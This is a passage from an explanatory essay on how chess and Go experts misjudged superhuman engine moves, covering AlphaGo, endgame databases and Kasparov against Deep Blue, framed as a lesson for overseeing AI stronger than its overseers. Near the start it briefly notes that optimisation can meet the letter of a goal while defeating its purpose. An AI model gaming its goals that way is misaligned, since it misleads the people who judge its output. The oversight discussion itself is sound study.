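# How expert players judged superhuman moves by AlphaGo and chess engines

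## How engines choose moves and how experts judge them

Computer programs called engines now play the board games chess and Go far better than any human. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the leading Go player of the previous decade, in March 2016. Engines sometimes choose moves that the best humans would not have found or would have rejected. Such a move is superhuman if it is strong. Grandmasters and Go professionals have judged engine moves in public for decades, as opponents, commentators and authors. Their first verdicts have often been wrong, because they have called good moves mistakes and sometimes taken mistakes for deep ideas.

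People who study the supervision of AI care about these verdicts because the experts, like anyone who oversees a very capable system, must judge the output of a system stronger than they are. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised experts. It argues that such surprises matter for safety because the same optimisation that produces a brilliant solution can also produce one that meets the letter of a goal but defeats its purpose. One account comes from Marc Lanctot, who watched move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee from DeepMind's London office and recalls that many people in the room could not explain it. The problem is milder in board games because each game ends with a result that evaluators can check.

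### Rules and ranks

A chess player wins by checkmate, an attack that the enemy king cannot escape, or when the opponent resigns. There is no margin of victory, and many games between strong players end in a draw. The international chess federation, FIDE, awards the highest title, grandmaster, for life to players who have reached a rating of 2500 and produced grandmaster-level results over at least 27 games (FIDE, 2023).

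In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones never move, but a player who fills every vacant point next to an enemy group captures it. Under the rules in the British Go Association's *How to Play*, each side scores a point for every vacant intersection it surrounds and every stone it captures, and the higher total wins. Black moves first, an advantage worth about seven points, so White receives compensation called komi. Tournaments often set komi at 7.5 because the half point prevents a draw. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with up to nine handicap stones on the board, roughly one for each grade of difference.

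Go ranks rise from kyu, for learners, to amateur dan and then professional dan, a separate scale whose top rank is 9-dan. An advantage of one amateur rank gives a player about a 79% chance of winning, according to Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo. The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* list Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo beat in October 2015, as a professional 2-dan and Lee Sedol as a 9-dan.

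### Two kinds of engine

Every position in chess or Go has an exact value, the result if both sides play perfectly, but nobody can compute it for most positions. Silver and colleagues estimate that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, while Go has about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game. That leaves far too many continuations to examine, so an engine has to stop searching at some point and estimate who is winning. Deep Blue and AlphaGo did this in very different ways.

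Deep Blue relied on speed. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, gives its rate as 200 million positions a second, against about two for Kasparov. At the end of each line of moves it applied a hand-built scoring rule. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how such a rule works in Stockfish, a later engine of very similar design. The program measures features of the position, such as the pieces each side has left, their mobility and the safety of the kings. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

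score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

The sum is reliable only in a quiet position, so the program first plays out any pending captures. It then works backwards through the tree of continuations, assuming that each side picks the move that scores best for itself, and skips branches that provably cannot affect the choice. Deep Blue's designers took their features from the human literature. In their slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, they set the aim of putting every evaluation term from chess books onto the chip. Deep Blue's general ideas about chess therefore came largely from experts, and the machine added the ability to search further ahead.

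AlphaGo also started from human games, but nobody wrote its scoring rule. Its developers first trained a policy network, a neural network that proposes likely moves, on 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions not used in training, it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself and learned from the results. Finally, the developers used games that the improved copy had played against itself to train a value network, which estimates win probability, the chance that a given side wins from a position.

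AlphaGo combines its networks through tree search, which examines possible continuations before a move is chosen. Silver and colleagues describe how each simulated line starts at the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average evaluation of the earlier lines that passed through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move and N is the number of earlier visits. The bonus therefore favors moves with a high P early in the search and shrinks as their visits increase. At the end of each line, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout to the end of the game, then passes that average back up the line. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the most visited move.

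The P in this formula came from the network that imitated humans. A copy of that network improved by self-play was a stronger player but made the search worse, presumably because humans consider a wider range of promising moves. Human habits therefore influenced which moves AlphaGo examined first, but it used its evaluations to choose which one to play. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

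AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, learned without human games. It was given only the rules and began by playing at random. From games against itself, a single network learned both to propose moves and to predict results. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero lost no games, though it searched 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Until then, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), every strong chess program had combined Deep Blue's style of search with rules specific to chess. Experts who disagreed with AlphaZero could no longer assume that its judgement came from the books they had read.

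### Win probability against margin

AlphaGo's training rewarded a win with +1 and a loss with −1, whatever the score. Suppose that late in a game, White can choose between two moves. One seals off a border and wins by half a point in 98 games out of 100. The other invades Black's territory, winning by twenty points in 80 games out of 100 and losing by ten in the other 20. The invasion has a much better average margin, 14 points against about half a point. A program that maximises win probability still plays the sealing move, which a spectator counting territory would see as giving up twenty points.

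VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, giving this explanation after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point. Ke played Black and komi was 7.5 points, so he lost despite finishing seven points ahead on the board. A year earlier, the blogger Irpan (2016) had interpreted AlphaGo's play against Lee the same way, seeing the points it gave up as consolidation and loose play by a game program as a reason for its opponent to be afraid.

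Safety does not account for all of the slackness, though. Some of it is closer to indifference. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, model win probability as an S-shaped function of the lead:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−βm))

Here m is the expected lead in points after komi, and β grows as the game becomes settled. If β = 0.5, a careless move that loses two points in a level game cuts the win probability from 50% to 27%. For a player ten points ahead, the same loss cuts it from 99.3% to 98.2%. Further ahead still, the difference is smaller than the error in the program's estimate, so the program has no basis for preferring the better move. A slack move played then gains nothing in return for the points it loses.

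The same group then built a program for the 9-by-9 board that can also aim for a higher score. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) report that humans who checked the play found fewer suboptimal moves by this program than by Leela Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaGo's principles.

Morandin and colleagues explain that rewarding a program directly for its margin of victory tends to weaken its play, because the search averages over many continuations and a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a near-certain win by half a point. In the experiments in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), a program trained on the final score learned, but its progress stopped early and it ended up weaker than a comparable program trained on wins and losses.

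### How an expert judges a move, and two ways to fail

An expert who examines two positions a second cannot search the way Deep Blue did. Instead, the expert first recognizes a handful of promising moves from having seen thousands of similar positions, then reads ahead on a few of them until the outcome seems clear. AlphaGo's policy network gives some idea of how far recognition alone can go, since without any search AlphaGo's networks matched the best earlier Go programs, which simulated thousands of games for each move.

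When players can't read any further, meaning they can't work out more moves ahead, they rely on inherited rules. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, gives the example of the shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. Go players learn from a young age that it belongs on the third or fourth line from the edge. Joseki, the standard sequences of corner moves traditionally considered fair to both sides, are similar rules. Such rules save players an enormous amount of reading but also discourage them from doing that reading again.

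An expert can misjudge a move by not seeing far enough ahead. Suppose an engine gives up a rook to force checkmate eleven moves later, and a grandmaster who doesn't see the checkmate calls the move a blunder. Showing the grandmaster the eleven moves would remove the objection, because the mistake was in calculation, not in understanding of chess.

Experts can also misjudge a move because they hold a wrong general belief. Suppose a Go professional condemns an early corner move because it lets the opponent face the centre, and professionals as a group overrate the value of facing the centre. Playing out the next twenty moves will not help much, because the professional will judge the final position using the same belief and still think the engine's side stands worse. That belief will also have distorted verdicts on many other positions.

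The two failures are hard to tell apart in practice, because players choose which moves to read based on what they already believe. A player who is sure that a move is bad does not read it, and so misses a continuation that would have been easy to find. An apparent failure to read far enough may therefore come from a bad rule. A fair test is to show the expert the continuation. If the expert changes the verdict at once but keeps their other opinions, they probably had not read far enough.

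### Four kinds of evidence

Nobody disputes the result of a game as evidence, but it contains very little information. Learning from it is called outcome feedback. A game of Go produces one win or loss for about 150 moves, and the expert has to work out which of them were responsible, a problem called credit assignment. A researcher whom the University of Toronto interviewed about the Lee Sedol match said it is generally quite difficult in Go to decide which moves are decisive. AlphaGo's developers had the same difficulty in training. When they took many positions from each human game, the value network memorised who had won and did poorly on new positions. They solved this by using 30 million positions, each from a separate game, which is more games than any professional will ever see.

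Playing out continuations on the board is more specific. If a critic says that a move loses a group, the players can set up the position and try to capture the group. This method suits failures of depth very well, but the players may miss the best reply for either side. A line that seems to refute a superhuman move may therefore show only that its critics could not find the right follow-up.

Engine analysis gives a stronger player's estimate of the position and the moves it expects from both sides. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022), a collection of professional games with computer analysis, uses five outputs of the engine KataGo: win probability, score difference, the uncertainty of the score, the likely owner of each point and the recommended moves. Engines that report only win probability are less suited to this work because their estimates swing sharply when the score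 is close. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains that KataGo's designers gave the score some weight in its choice of moves partly to make it more useful for analysing human games.

These figures are estimates. AlphaGo's value network learned to predict who wins when a strong program plays both sides, so a human might lose from a position it rates at 90%. And if an expert checks an engine's move with the same engine, agreement proves little, because the engine is likely to miss whatever it missed the first time.

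For chess positions with only a few pieces left, programmers have worked backwards from every possible ending and stored the true result with best play. These endgame databases contain exact results rather than estimates, so they can be used to correct grandmasters, textbooks and engines. They cover only a tiny part of chess, and nothing comparable exists for full-board Go. They also give no reasons, so a grandmaster can look up that a position is won, play through the winning moves, and still not be able to explain their purpose.

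## Chess endgame databases that contradicted the experts

Chess players had published verdicts on endings with four or five pieces for more than two centuries before computers could check them. In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories began to compute the exact result of every position in such endings. Belle, a chess machine he had built, could then use the resulting databases to play these endings without error.

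### Working backwards from checkmate

A program building an endgame database first lists every arrangement of the pieces. When White has a king and queen against Black's king and rook, many arrangements are equivalent because, without pawns, rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in the Turing Institute report *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, count 462 different placements of the two kings. The queen and rook can each stand on 64 squares, which makes 462 × 64 × 64, or about 1.9 million arrangements for each side to move. A fifth piece raises the figure to about 121 million.

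The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It marks every position in which White has already given checkmate, or has captured the rook and reached a won ending of queen against bare king.
2. It marks every position with White to move in which at least one move leads to a marked position.
3. It marks every position with Black to move in which Black has legal moves and all of them lead to marked positions.
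4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a full pass adds nothing new.

Along the way it records d, the number of moves White still needs. The finished positions of step 1 have d = 0. White takes the quickest route and Black the slowest:

White to move: d = 1 + the smallest d that White can reach

Black to move: d = the largest d that Black can reach

The method uses no estimates. From a marked position, White always has a move that brings the goal closer whatever Black replies, so White can always reach it. From an unmarked position, White cannot move to a marked one, and unless the game ends there, Black can always move to another unmarked position, so White cannot force a win. The result can be wrong only if the program has a bug, and Michie and Hayes-Michie wrote that the one known way to check a database was to build a second from scratch and compare the two.

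### Walter Browne's two attempts

Players had known since the eighteenth century that a queen beats a rook, and most thought the win was simple. In ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, a friend of Thompson's recalls that strong players at a New Jersey tournament called it "quite easy" and then repeatedly failed to win against Belle's database. The most prominent was Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several-time US champion. *Reference fallible endgame play* (Haworth, 2003) gives two games that Browne played with the queen in December 1978 and compares every move with the database.

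Under the fifty-move rule, a player may claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Both games began 31 moves from the win, the longest distance possible in this ending, so Browne could waste up to 19 moves and stay within the limit.

In the first game, on 19 December, Browne wasted only one of his first 16 moves. Belle then moved its rook to the far edge of the board, five files away from its king, and on the next move into the corner. Such defensive moves are the most likely to look wrong to a master, because players learn to keep the rook beside its king, where a queen has less chance of attacking both at once. Yet each was the only move that delayed the loss as long as possible, and over his next six moves Browne lost ten moves of progress. By move 33 he could no longer win within the limit. The players agreed to a draw on move 45, with the win still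 13 moves away.

Browne then studied the ending intensively, using the computer's analysis of the first game. On 30 December he started from a different position, and this time he captured the rook on move 50, having wasted 19 moves.

In the last part of that game, Browne used a method that a person could learn. From move 34, the same formation of all four pieces reappeared every three moves, one rank further down the board. When Black's rook reached the bottom rank, it could retreat no further, moved to the far corner, and was lost to a double attack. Browne wasted three moves along the way, so this was not the fastest win, but he could repeat the method without working out each position afresh.

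The change of result makes Browne's improvement look larger than it probably was. Haworth models a player who picks each winning move with a probability proportional to d^(−c), where d is the number of moves that would then remain and c measures skill. If c = 0, every winning move is equally likely. If c = 20, the player is nearly seven times as likely to choose a move that leaves ten moves to go as one that leaves eleven. Haworth starts by treating every whole number from 0 to 50 as an equally likely value of Browne's c, then updates the probabilities after each of Browne's moves. The estimates at the end of the two games are both roughly 20.

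Luck may also have helped Browne. When several defences held out equally long, Belle apparently chose among them at random. Haworth calculates that if Belle had chosen the ones a human finds hardest, Browne would have lost about another quarter of a move on average, perhaps enough for a second draw. Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, tested this idea in the same ending and found that human subjects made larger errors on average against a program designed to provoke mistakes than against an ordinary database program. The exact length of a win therefore only partly indicates how hard people will find it.

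### Two bishops against a knight

The experts were right about the result of queen against rook, though they underestimated the difficulty. They were wrong about the result of two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive formation in which the knight stands diagonally next to a corner square with its king nearby. They believed that the bishops won in most cases but could not win once the defender had reached this formation. Every authority since had agreed, according to *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), an article by John Roycroft in EG, the quarterly endgame magazine he edited.

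Roycroft had come close to overturning the verdict himself. In a 1972 book he showed that White can force the defenders out of their corner, but he didn't settle whether they could set up the same formation in another corner. He wrote that it looked as if they could.

In 1983 Thompson asked Roycroft which five-piece ending to compute, and Roycroft had no doubt that it should be two bishops against a knight. Thompson's database showed that White wins from the Kling and Horwitz position and from almost every other position, except some in which Black draws quickly. The longest win took 66 moves without a capture, though Roycroft noted that the correct maximum might be 67.

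A defender could therefore claim a draw under the fifty-move rule in a position that was provably lost. Roycroft wrote that this ending also required a change to the rule. FIDE allowed more moves in certain endings for some years, but databases kept revealing longer wins, and in 1992 FIDE abolished the exceptions.

Roycroft warned in the same article against trusting computers blindly in unexplored territory, but he accepted the result once he saw the winning line. His mistake in 1972 therefore looks like a failure to calculate far enough ahead, though that was hardly possible. In the longest line, the famous formation appears after 21 moves, with some 45 still to come. Roycroft had analysed correctly up to the point where he had to judge the position by its appearance, and generations of authors had told him what the answer should be.

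Databases also showed that experts had praised individual moves that were mistakes. Notes published by ChessBase discuss an ending with queens and a pawn, from a game between Leonid Shamkovich and Wirthensohn, that the annotator submitted to Belle. Shamkovich and another grandmaster, Pal Benko, both gave an exclamation mark to White's 82nd move, a queen move that threw away the win. Any of three king moves would have kept it. The annotator reasonably explains that the queen had more scope on its previous square, but both grandmasters certainly knew that queens need scope, and the principle had not led them to the right move.

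### Roycroft against the database

Roycroft then tried to learn the bishops' ending from the database. He started with ten listings of best play from Thompson, with all the equally fast alternatives listed before each move. He divided the win into five phases by comparing these listings.

White first spends 11 or 12 moves freeing a trapped king or bishop. Over the next 14 or 15, Black retreats into the Kling and Horwitz formation, and White then drives the defenders out of it. The next 23 or so moves appear in no book. Black repeatedly seems about to escape, and Roycroft's article in EG describes White's play as marked at times by "excruciating slowness and mystery". White wins the knight in the final phase, which lasts about a dozen moves.

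Roycroft worked with the full database at length, and researchers later tested how well he could play the ending. Michie and Hayes-Michie, who considered him the world's foremost endgame scholar, wrote that he could not master the whole ending but achieved "at least partial mastery". Roycroft gave his own account in *Expert Against Oracle* (1988). In *Ideas on Knowledge Synthesis Stemming from the KBBKN Endgame* (1987), Michie and Bratko started from the ending to consider how machines might produce knowledge.

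A later version of Roycroft's five phases gives some idea of what he had learned. In 1983 he had written only that White forces the defenders out by a manoeuvre like the one in his book. The later version adds that White aims for one of four known positions from which Black cannot rebuild the formation in any corner. A player can memorise these and steer towards them. The description of the mysterious phase hardly changed, and it contains no comparable target for those 23 moves. Roycroft wrote the later version as a short example for other analysts, so it may leave out some of what he knew.

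Roycroft had difficulty despite good feedback. The database identified every wasted move and showed how many moves it lost, so he did not face the problem of credit assignment. It had also overturned a verdict that had stood since 1851. But to play the ending without the database, he needed rules that would also apply to positions he had never seen. He had to invent these himself, because he could use the database to show that a rule was bad but not to find a better one.

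### A 71-move win that masters could not explain

Michie and Hayes-Michie moved on to an ending they expected to be even less accessible to people, a queen against two bishops. Thompson's database had contradicted the textbooks here too, and its longest win took 71 moves. Roycroft sent those moves to 13 masters and analysts, including the grandmasters John Nunn, Jon Speelman, Jan Timman and Benko. He asked them to describe the main features of the play and, if they could, to suggest underlying principles and name the patterns they saw.

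Only three replied, all on condition of anonymity. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had apparently awed the others, but they may have been busy or had other reasons for not replying.

The masters who replied disagreed about whether the win had any structure. One found it very hard to understand and could see no special phases, only some recurring features, such as the queen's sudden moves to distant squares. Another divided it into three phases of 10, 33 and 28 moves and compared the queen to a sheepdog driving sheep into a pen.

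The remaining respondent, an analyst who wrote at much greater length, could name many of the manoeuvres and found all of them familiar, but worried that the computer might have used new manoeuvres that went unnoticed because they were new. The analyst also wondered whether the phases people describe really exist, or whether people invent them to translate the play for humans. On how a player might find the manoeuvres in the right order, the analyst wrote that "quite possibly there is no such organized pattern (this I suspect)".

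Even so, the analyst thought the database had taught players something valuable. Those who knew the ending was a win would now try to win it, where they might previously have agreed a draw. They needed only an organised procedure that worked, like the one at the end of Browne's second game, even if it was not the shortest route. The analyst expected to teach the ending by devising patterns, "real or imaginary".

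In the 1760s, del Rio and Lolli analysed a position in which the bishops hold out against the queen. The same respondent reported that the computer's findings appeared to confirm their analysis.

### Michie's concern about unreadable knowledge

A chess endgame database gives correct answers without reasons. Donald Michie, the Turing Institute's chief scientist, cared about these endings because he expected the same problem outside chess. Michie and Hayes-Michie argued that a computer's rules should take a form that both machines and people can interpret. Without such rules, they thought it dangerous to automate critical functions such as air-traffic control and warnings of nuclear accidents.

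Michie used the term "human window" for the kind of knowledge that people can work with. Van Emden and Vellino apply the idea to chess endgames in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. A program can play an ending by storing the answer to every position, which takes enormous memory and almost no calculation. Or it can store little more than the rules and calculate everything afresh, which takes little memory but enormous calculation. People can do neither, so they need something in between, a modest number of concepts that reduce the calculation to what they can manage at the board.

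Michie's group wanted programs that would extract such concepts from a database and teach them to experts. Other researchers took up this goal decades later, when they taught grandmasters from AlphaZero's positions. In 1988 the work was at a very early stage. The group's program CIGOL was learning to recognise illegal positions with two kings and a rook, such as those in which the kings stand next to each other. After a user gave it two examples, it proposed a rule that was far too broad, and the user rejected it. CIGOL then invented a relation that linked rank 4 to rank 5 and rank 5 to rank 6, and the user, prompted for a name, typed "adjacent".

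## Kasparov's reading of Deep Blue's moves in 1997

Garry Kasparov played Deep Blue in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997. Unlike an expert with an endgame database, he could not look up whether a move was right. He saw the machine's moves and how long it took over them, and he had to guess the reasons. He sometimes gave the machine too much credit and sometimes too little.

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 the year before, and most experts predicted another comfortable win. He won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the sixth in 19 moves, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an eyewitness report by Schaeffer and Plaat, quotes a Time magazine essay in which Kasparov described his preparation. He had followed the usual advice for playing computers, which was to avoid early fights, manoeuvre slowly and wait for positional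 mistakes, which are errors in placing pieces rather than in calculation. Programs of the 1990s also usually took a pawn if they could, even when the opponent got better-placed pieces in return. Kasparov reasonably expected Deep Blue to play like this, and he judged its moves accordingly.

### The rook move in game 1

Kasparov, playing White, was winning the first game by move 44. He had two pawns side by side, each two squares from becoming a queen. Deep Blue had two rooks against a rook and a bishop, and could have given check with one of its rooks. Instead it moved that rook to d1 (written 44...Rd1), where it gave no check and did nothing to stop the pawns. Kasparov pushed a pawn and Deep Blue's team resigned.

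The statistician Nate Silver made the move famous in his 2012 book on prediction, *The Signal and the Noise*. By his account, a bug kept Deep Blue from choosing a move, so it played a random one. In Boyd's retelling in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, Kasparov supposedly puzzled over the move all evening and, with help from his own chess computer, decided that it came from calculation far deeper than his.

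That conclusion would not have been foolish. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014) reprints notes that the grandmaster John Nunn wrote on the game in 1997. In Nunn's main line, the natural check also loses, but only after a long run of further checks that lasts until move 58. A machine that had calculated this whole line might have had no reason to prefer the check.

The evidence for the bug is good. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, described it in his book *Behind Deep Blue* ten years before Silver's book appeared. In the online discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Hyatt first called the story nonsense, arguing that no programmer would tell an engine to play at random, but he accepted the bug after another participant quoted Hsu. According to Hsu, Deep Blue had selected the check. The same time-handling bug had earlier made a smaller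 version of the machine give away a pawn in a training game. Hsu's colleague Joe Hoane fixed it on the night after game 1. The random move was therefore an accident, and some retellings make it sound more deliberate by calling it a "fail-safe".

The evidence for Kasparov's reaction is weaker. Murray Campbell, another of Deep Blue's designers, was Silver's source on the bug. Coldewey, in *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match*, quotes Campbell as saying only that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue". Finley (2012), in *Did a Computer Bug Help Deep Blue Beat Kasparov?*, reports Campbell as saying definitely that Kasparov took the move as a sign of superior intelligence. But Boyd and *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, attribute those words to Silver.

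Retellings disagree about which move it was. Finley confuses it with a subtle defensive move from game 2. World Chess' *A Documentary about the Epic Match Between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue* (2014) puts the crucial moment at move 44 of game 2, where Deep Blue made a different mistake.

The story that game 1 rattled Kasparov fits badly with what he and his camp wrote in 1997. In his Time essay, he said that his strategy had worked perfectly in game 1 and that game 2 was the one that scarred him. In *A new era*, a book from Kasparov's camp, Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich write that Deep Blue played game 1 just as they expected a computer to play, and that their suspicions began the night after game 2. Hyatt had never seen Kasparov say that anything in game 1 rattled him.

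One piece of evidence from the time supports this account. Nunn's notes refer readers to an analysis of the missed check by Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, so someone close to Kasparov took the question seriously. Kasparov may well have spent an evening looking for a deep idea behind a meaningless move, as commentators later did with some of AlphaGo's real errors. The further claim that the move cost him the match is speculation.

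### Two moves that looked human

Deep Blue played White in game 2, on 4 May. After 35 moves each side had a queen, two rooks, a bishop and seven pawns, and the pawns in the middle blocked one another. Deep Blue had lined up both rooks on the a-file, the column at the left edge of the board, behind a pawn that could capture one of Kasparov's pawns.

The obvious plan for a computer was to move its queen into Kasparov's position and take two weak pawns. Kasparov would then have advanced a central pawn from e5 to e4, opening lines for his queen and bishop and giving him real chances. Grandmasters among the spectators predicted exactly this sequence, according to The Independent's *Chess* column.

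Deep Blue exchanged pawns instead (36.axb5), which opened the a-file for its rooks. It then moved its bishop to e4 (37.Be4), where it attacked nothing but blocked the pawn that Kasparov needed to advance. He now had no active plan, and Deep Blue's queen and rook slowly entered his position along the open file. Nunn thought the game was lost for Black by move 38.

Strong players admire this kind of restraint but did not expect it from a machine. Nunn noted that most programs, including the commercial engines Fritz and Hiarcs, immediately went for the pawns. Kasparov wrote in Time that Deep Blue had shown "a very human sense of danger".

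In *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (New York Times, 1997), Friedel told a story about why such judgement seemed impossible to program. He once showed a position with equal forces to Walter Browne, the grandmaster who had struggled against Belle. Browne said White was winning because it controlled more space. Friedel counted the squares and found that each side controlled the same number, but Browne replied that some of them didn't count. Two years later the former world champion Max Euwe gave Friedel the same answer about the same position, and neither player could say how to tell which squares mattered.

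Kasparov's camp spent the evening after game 2 comparing Deep Blue's moves with those of their own computers. According to Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich, the team was bothered that Deep Blue had played like an ordinary program in game 1 and like a very strong grandmaster in game 2. It also bothered them that the machine had taken fifteen minutes on its 35th move, after three or four minutes on nearly every earlier one. They did consider the innocent explanation that IBM had hidden the machine's new abilities in the first game.

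After game 3, on 6 May, Kasparov suggested in front of the audience that people might have been choosing moves for Deep Blue. By then he knew that the machine had allowed a draw at the end of game 2. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, he argued that only the best players in the world could have found the bishop move, yet the same opponent had then missed an easy draw, and he knew how computers played. During the match he also attributed one of Deep Blue's moves to "the hand of God".

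Schaeffer and Plaat point out a gap in the argument. An engine that searches to a certain depth can play superbly when everything important happens within that depth and still miss something just beyond it. The consequences of the bishop move were within Deep Blue's search depth, but the draw was a few moves too deep. A human who understands a position well enough to find the bishop move will usually notice the draw too, so finding one and missing the other looked to Kasparov like the work of two different players.

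Kasparov judged the move correctly and was wrong only about who had found it. He saw at once that it was very strong, and he thought a top grandmaster could have found it, so it was not a superhuman move.

### What Deep Blue's logs showed

Kasparov asked for printouts of the machine's calculations and complained in late May that he still did not have all of them. IBM later put the logs on its website. Hyatt reproduces the entry for move 37, which is less mysterious than Kasparov's account of the move. The scores are in hundredths of a pawn:

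| Depth of search | Time so far | Score of the queen move | Score of the bishop move | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 seconds or less | 53 | – | queen |
| 10 | 33 seconds | 55 | – | queen |
| 11 | 182 seconds | 32 | 37 | bishop |

Kasparov said a computer would choose the greedy queen move, which went after pawns, and Deep Blue did rank that move first until it had searched one level deeper. If it had stopped after half a minute, it would have played the queen move. When it switched to the bishop move, it rated the two moves a twentieth of a pawn apart. It played the bishop move after 199 seconds. Schaeffer and Plaat remembered it taking about fifteen minutes on this move, but Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich give that figure for move 35.

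Hyatt, who wrote the chess engine Crafty, gave it the same position on much newer hardware. Crafty also began with the queen move, but its score fell sharply after a few seconds and it switched to the bishop. Hyatt concludes that Kasparov miscalculated in believing that the queen move won a pawn. It doesn't, because Black can exchange rooks and then force the queens off the board. On this reading, Deep Blue needed only enough search depth at move 37, not a sense of danger. Schaeffer and Plaat differ slightly, saying that the queen move did win material but gave Kasparov a lot in return.

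Later engines have made the two moves look less remarkable. Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, found that Komodo 8, Stockfish 6 and Houdini 4 all chose the pawn exchange at move 36. But Komodo's analysis also showed that White could have invaded with the queen first and kept a large advantage, as long as the bishop went to e4 next. White mainly needed to stop Black's central pawn, and had more than one way to do it. Dann Corbit, in *Deep Blue*, posted a very long engine search of the position at move 37 that also chose the bishop move.

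Readers of Albert Silver's article objected that IBM could have edited the logs before releasing them, and that only a demonstration on the original machine would have settled the matter. IBM retired Deep Blue within months of the match and never offered one. The logs alone cannot rule out editing, but later engines largely resolve the objection because they show that a program can find these moves without help, which Kasparov could not believe. Newborn (2011), in *Beyond Deep Blue*, notes that nobody substantiated the suspicions, and that a 2003 film built around them offered no new evidence.

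Deep Blue had received human help of a kind before the game. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster whom IBM hired to find the machine's weaknesses, told the New York Times that when Deep Blue could open a file for a rook by exchanging pawns, it always did so too early. The team changed the program's scoring rule so that a rook earned points for standing on such a file before it was open. In game 2, Deep Blue could have exchanged pawns on the a-file from move 20, but it brought both rooks there first and waited until move 36. In 2017, The Conversation linked this change to the play that had unsettled Kasparov.

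Campbell, Hoane and Hsu's (2001) technical description of Deep Blue credits its success to this kind of chess knowledge, as well as to speed, special chips and a strong emphasis on searching some lines further than others. Kasparov was therefore partly right, because some of the judgement in game 2 did come from grandmasters, though through the scoring rule.

### The resignation

Kasparov resigned game 2 after Deep Blue's 45th move. A rook was attacking his queen, and exchanging queens would lose. The Independent's column, written before anyone had found a defence, ended with that exchange and called Black "totally helpless".

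Kasparov could instead have moved his queen to e3, letting White take his bishop, and then moved his rook to e8. White would have been a bishop ahead, but Kasparov could have drawn by checking the white king endlessly with his queen. Deep Blue had allowed this draw on the previous move, when it moved its king out of check to f1. Nunn's analysis shows that moving the king to h1 would still have won.

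Amateurs and analysts on the internet found the defence almost immediately. Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* lists a newsgroup post from the day of the game with the queen move in its title. Kasparov's team waited until lunch the next day to tell him, after a glass of wine. Schaeffer and Plaat write that he thought for five minutes and then agreed that he had missed a draw. On 6 May the IBM team's manager, C.J. Tan, announced that they had given Deep Blue the queen move to analyse. Deep Blue had not found the defence during the game, but Hartston (1997), in *Chess*, reports that this time it evaluated the position as a draw after several minutes.

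The analysts disagreed about how Black can answer White's best try, which is to advance the pawn on the right-hand edge. Hartston says that Black then loses if he captures the white bishop and must advance his own edge pawn instead. Keene (1997), in *How Kasparov lost*, gives a line in which the capture also draws. No endgame database can settle the question because twenty pieces and pawns are still on the board, and the Chessprogramming wiki calls the position only "possibly drawn". A draw is likely, but nobody has proved it the way Thompson proved his endings.

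Why Kasparov resigned matters more here than the exact value of the position. Keene thought Kasparov had let the machine's calculating power overawe him. Deep Blue had outplayed him for forty moves, and he may have taken this as evidence that it had also checked the finish. Schaeffer and Plaat give a simpler explanation, that he expected to lose and did not want to prolong the humiliation. If the strange rook move in game 1 affected the match at all, it may have done so here, by encouraging him to think the machine could calculate everything. One participant in Hyatt's discussion finds this plausible but admits it is a guess.

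Kasparov changed his verdict within minutes of seeing the drawing line, so he had understood the position well enough to find it himself. If Keene is right, Kasparov did not look for it because of what he believed about Deep Blue.

### Game 6 and Kasparov's change of mind

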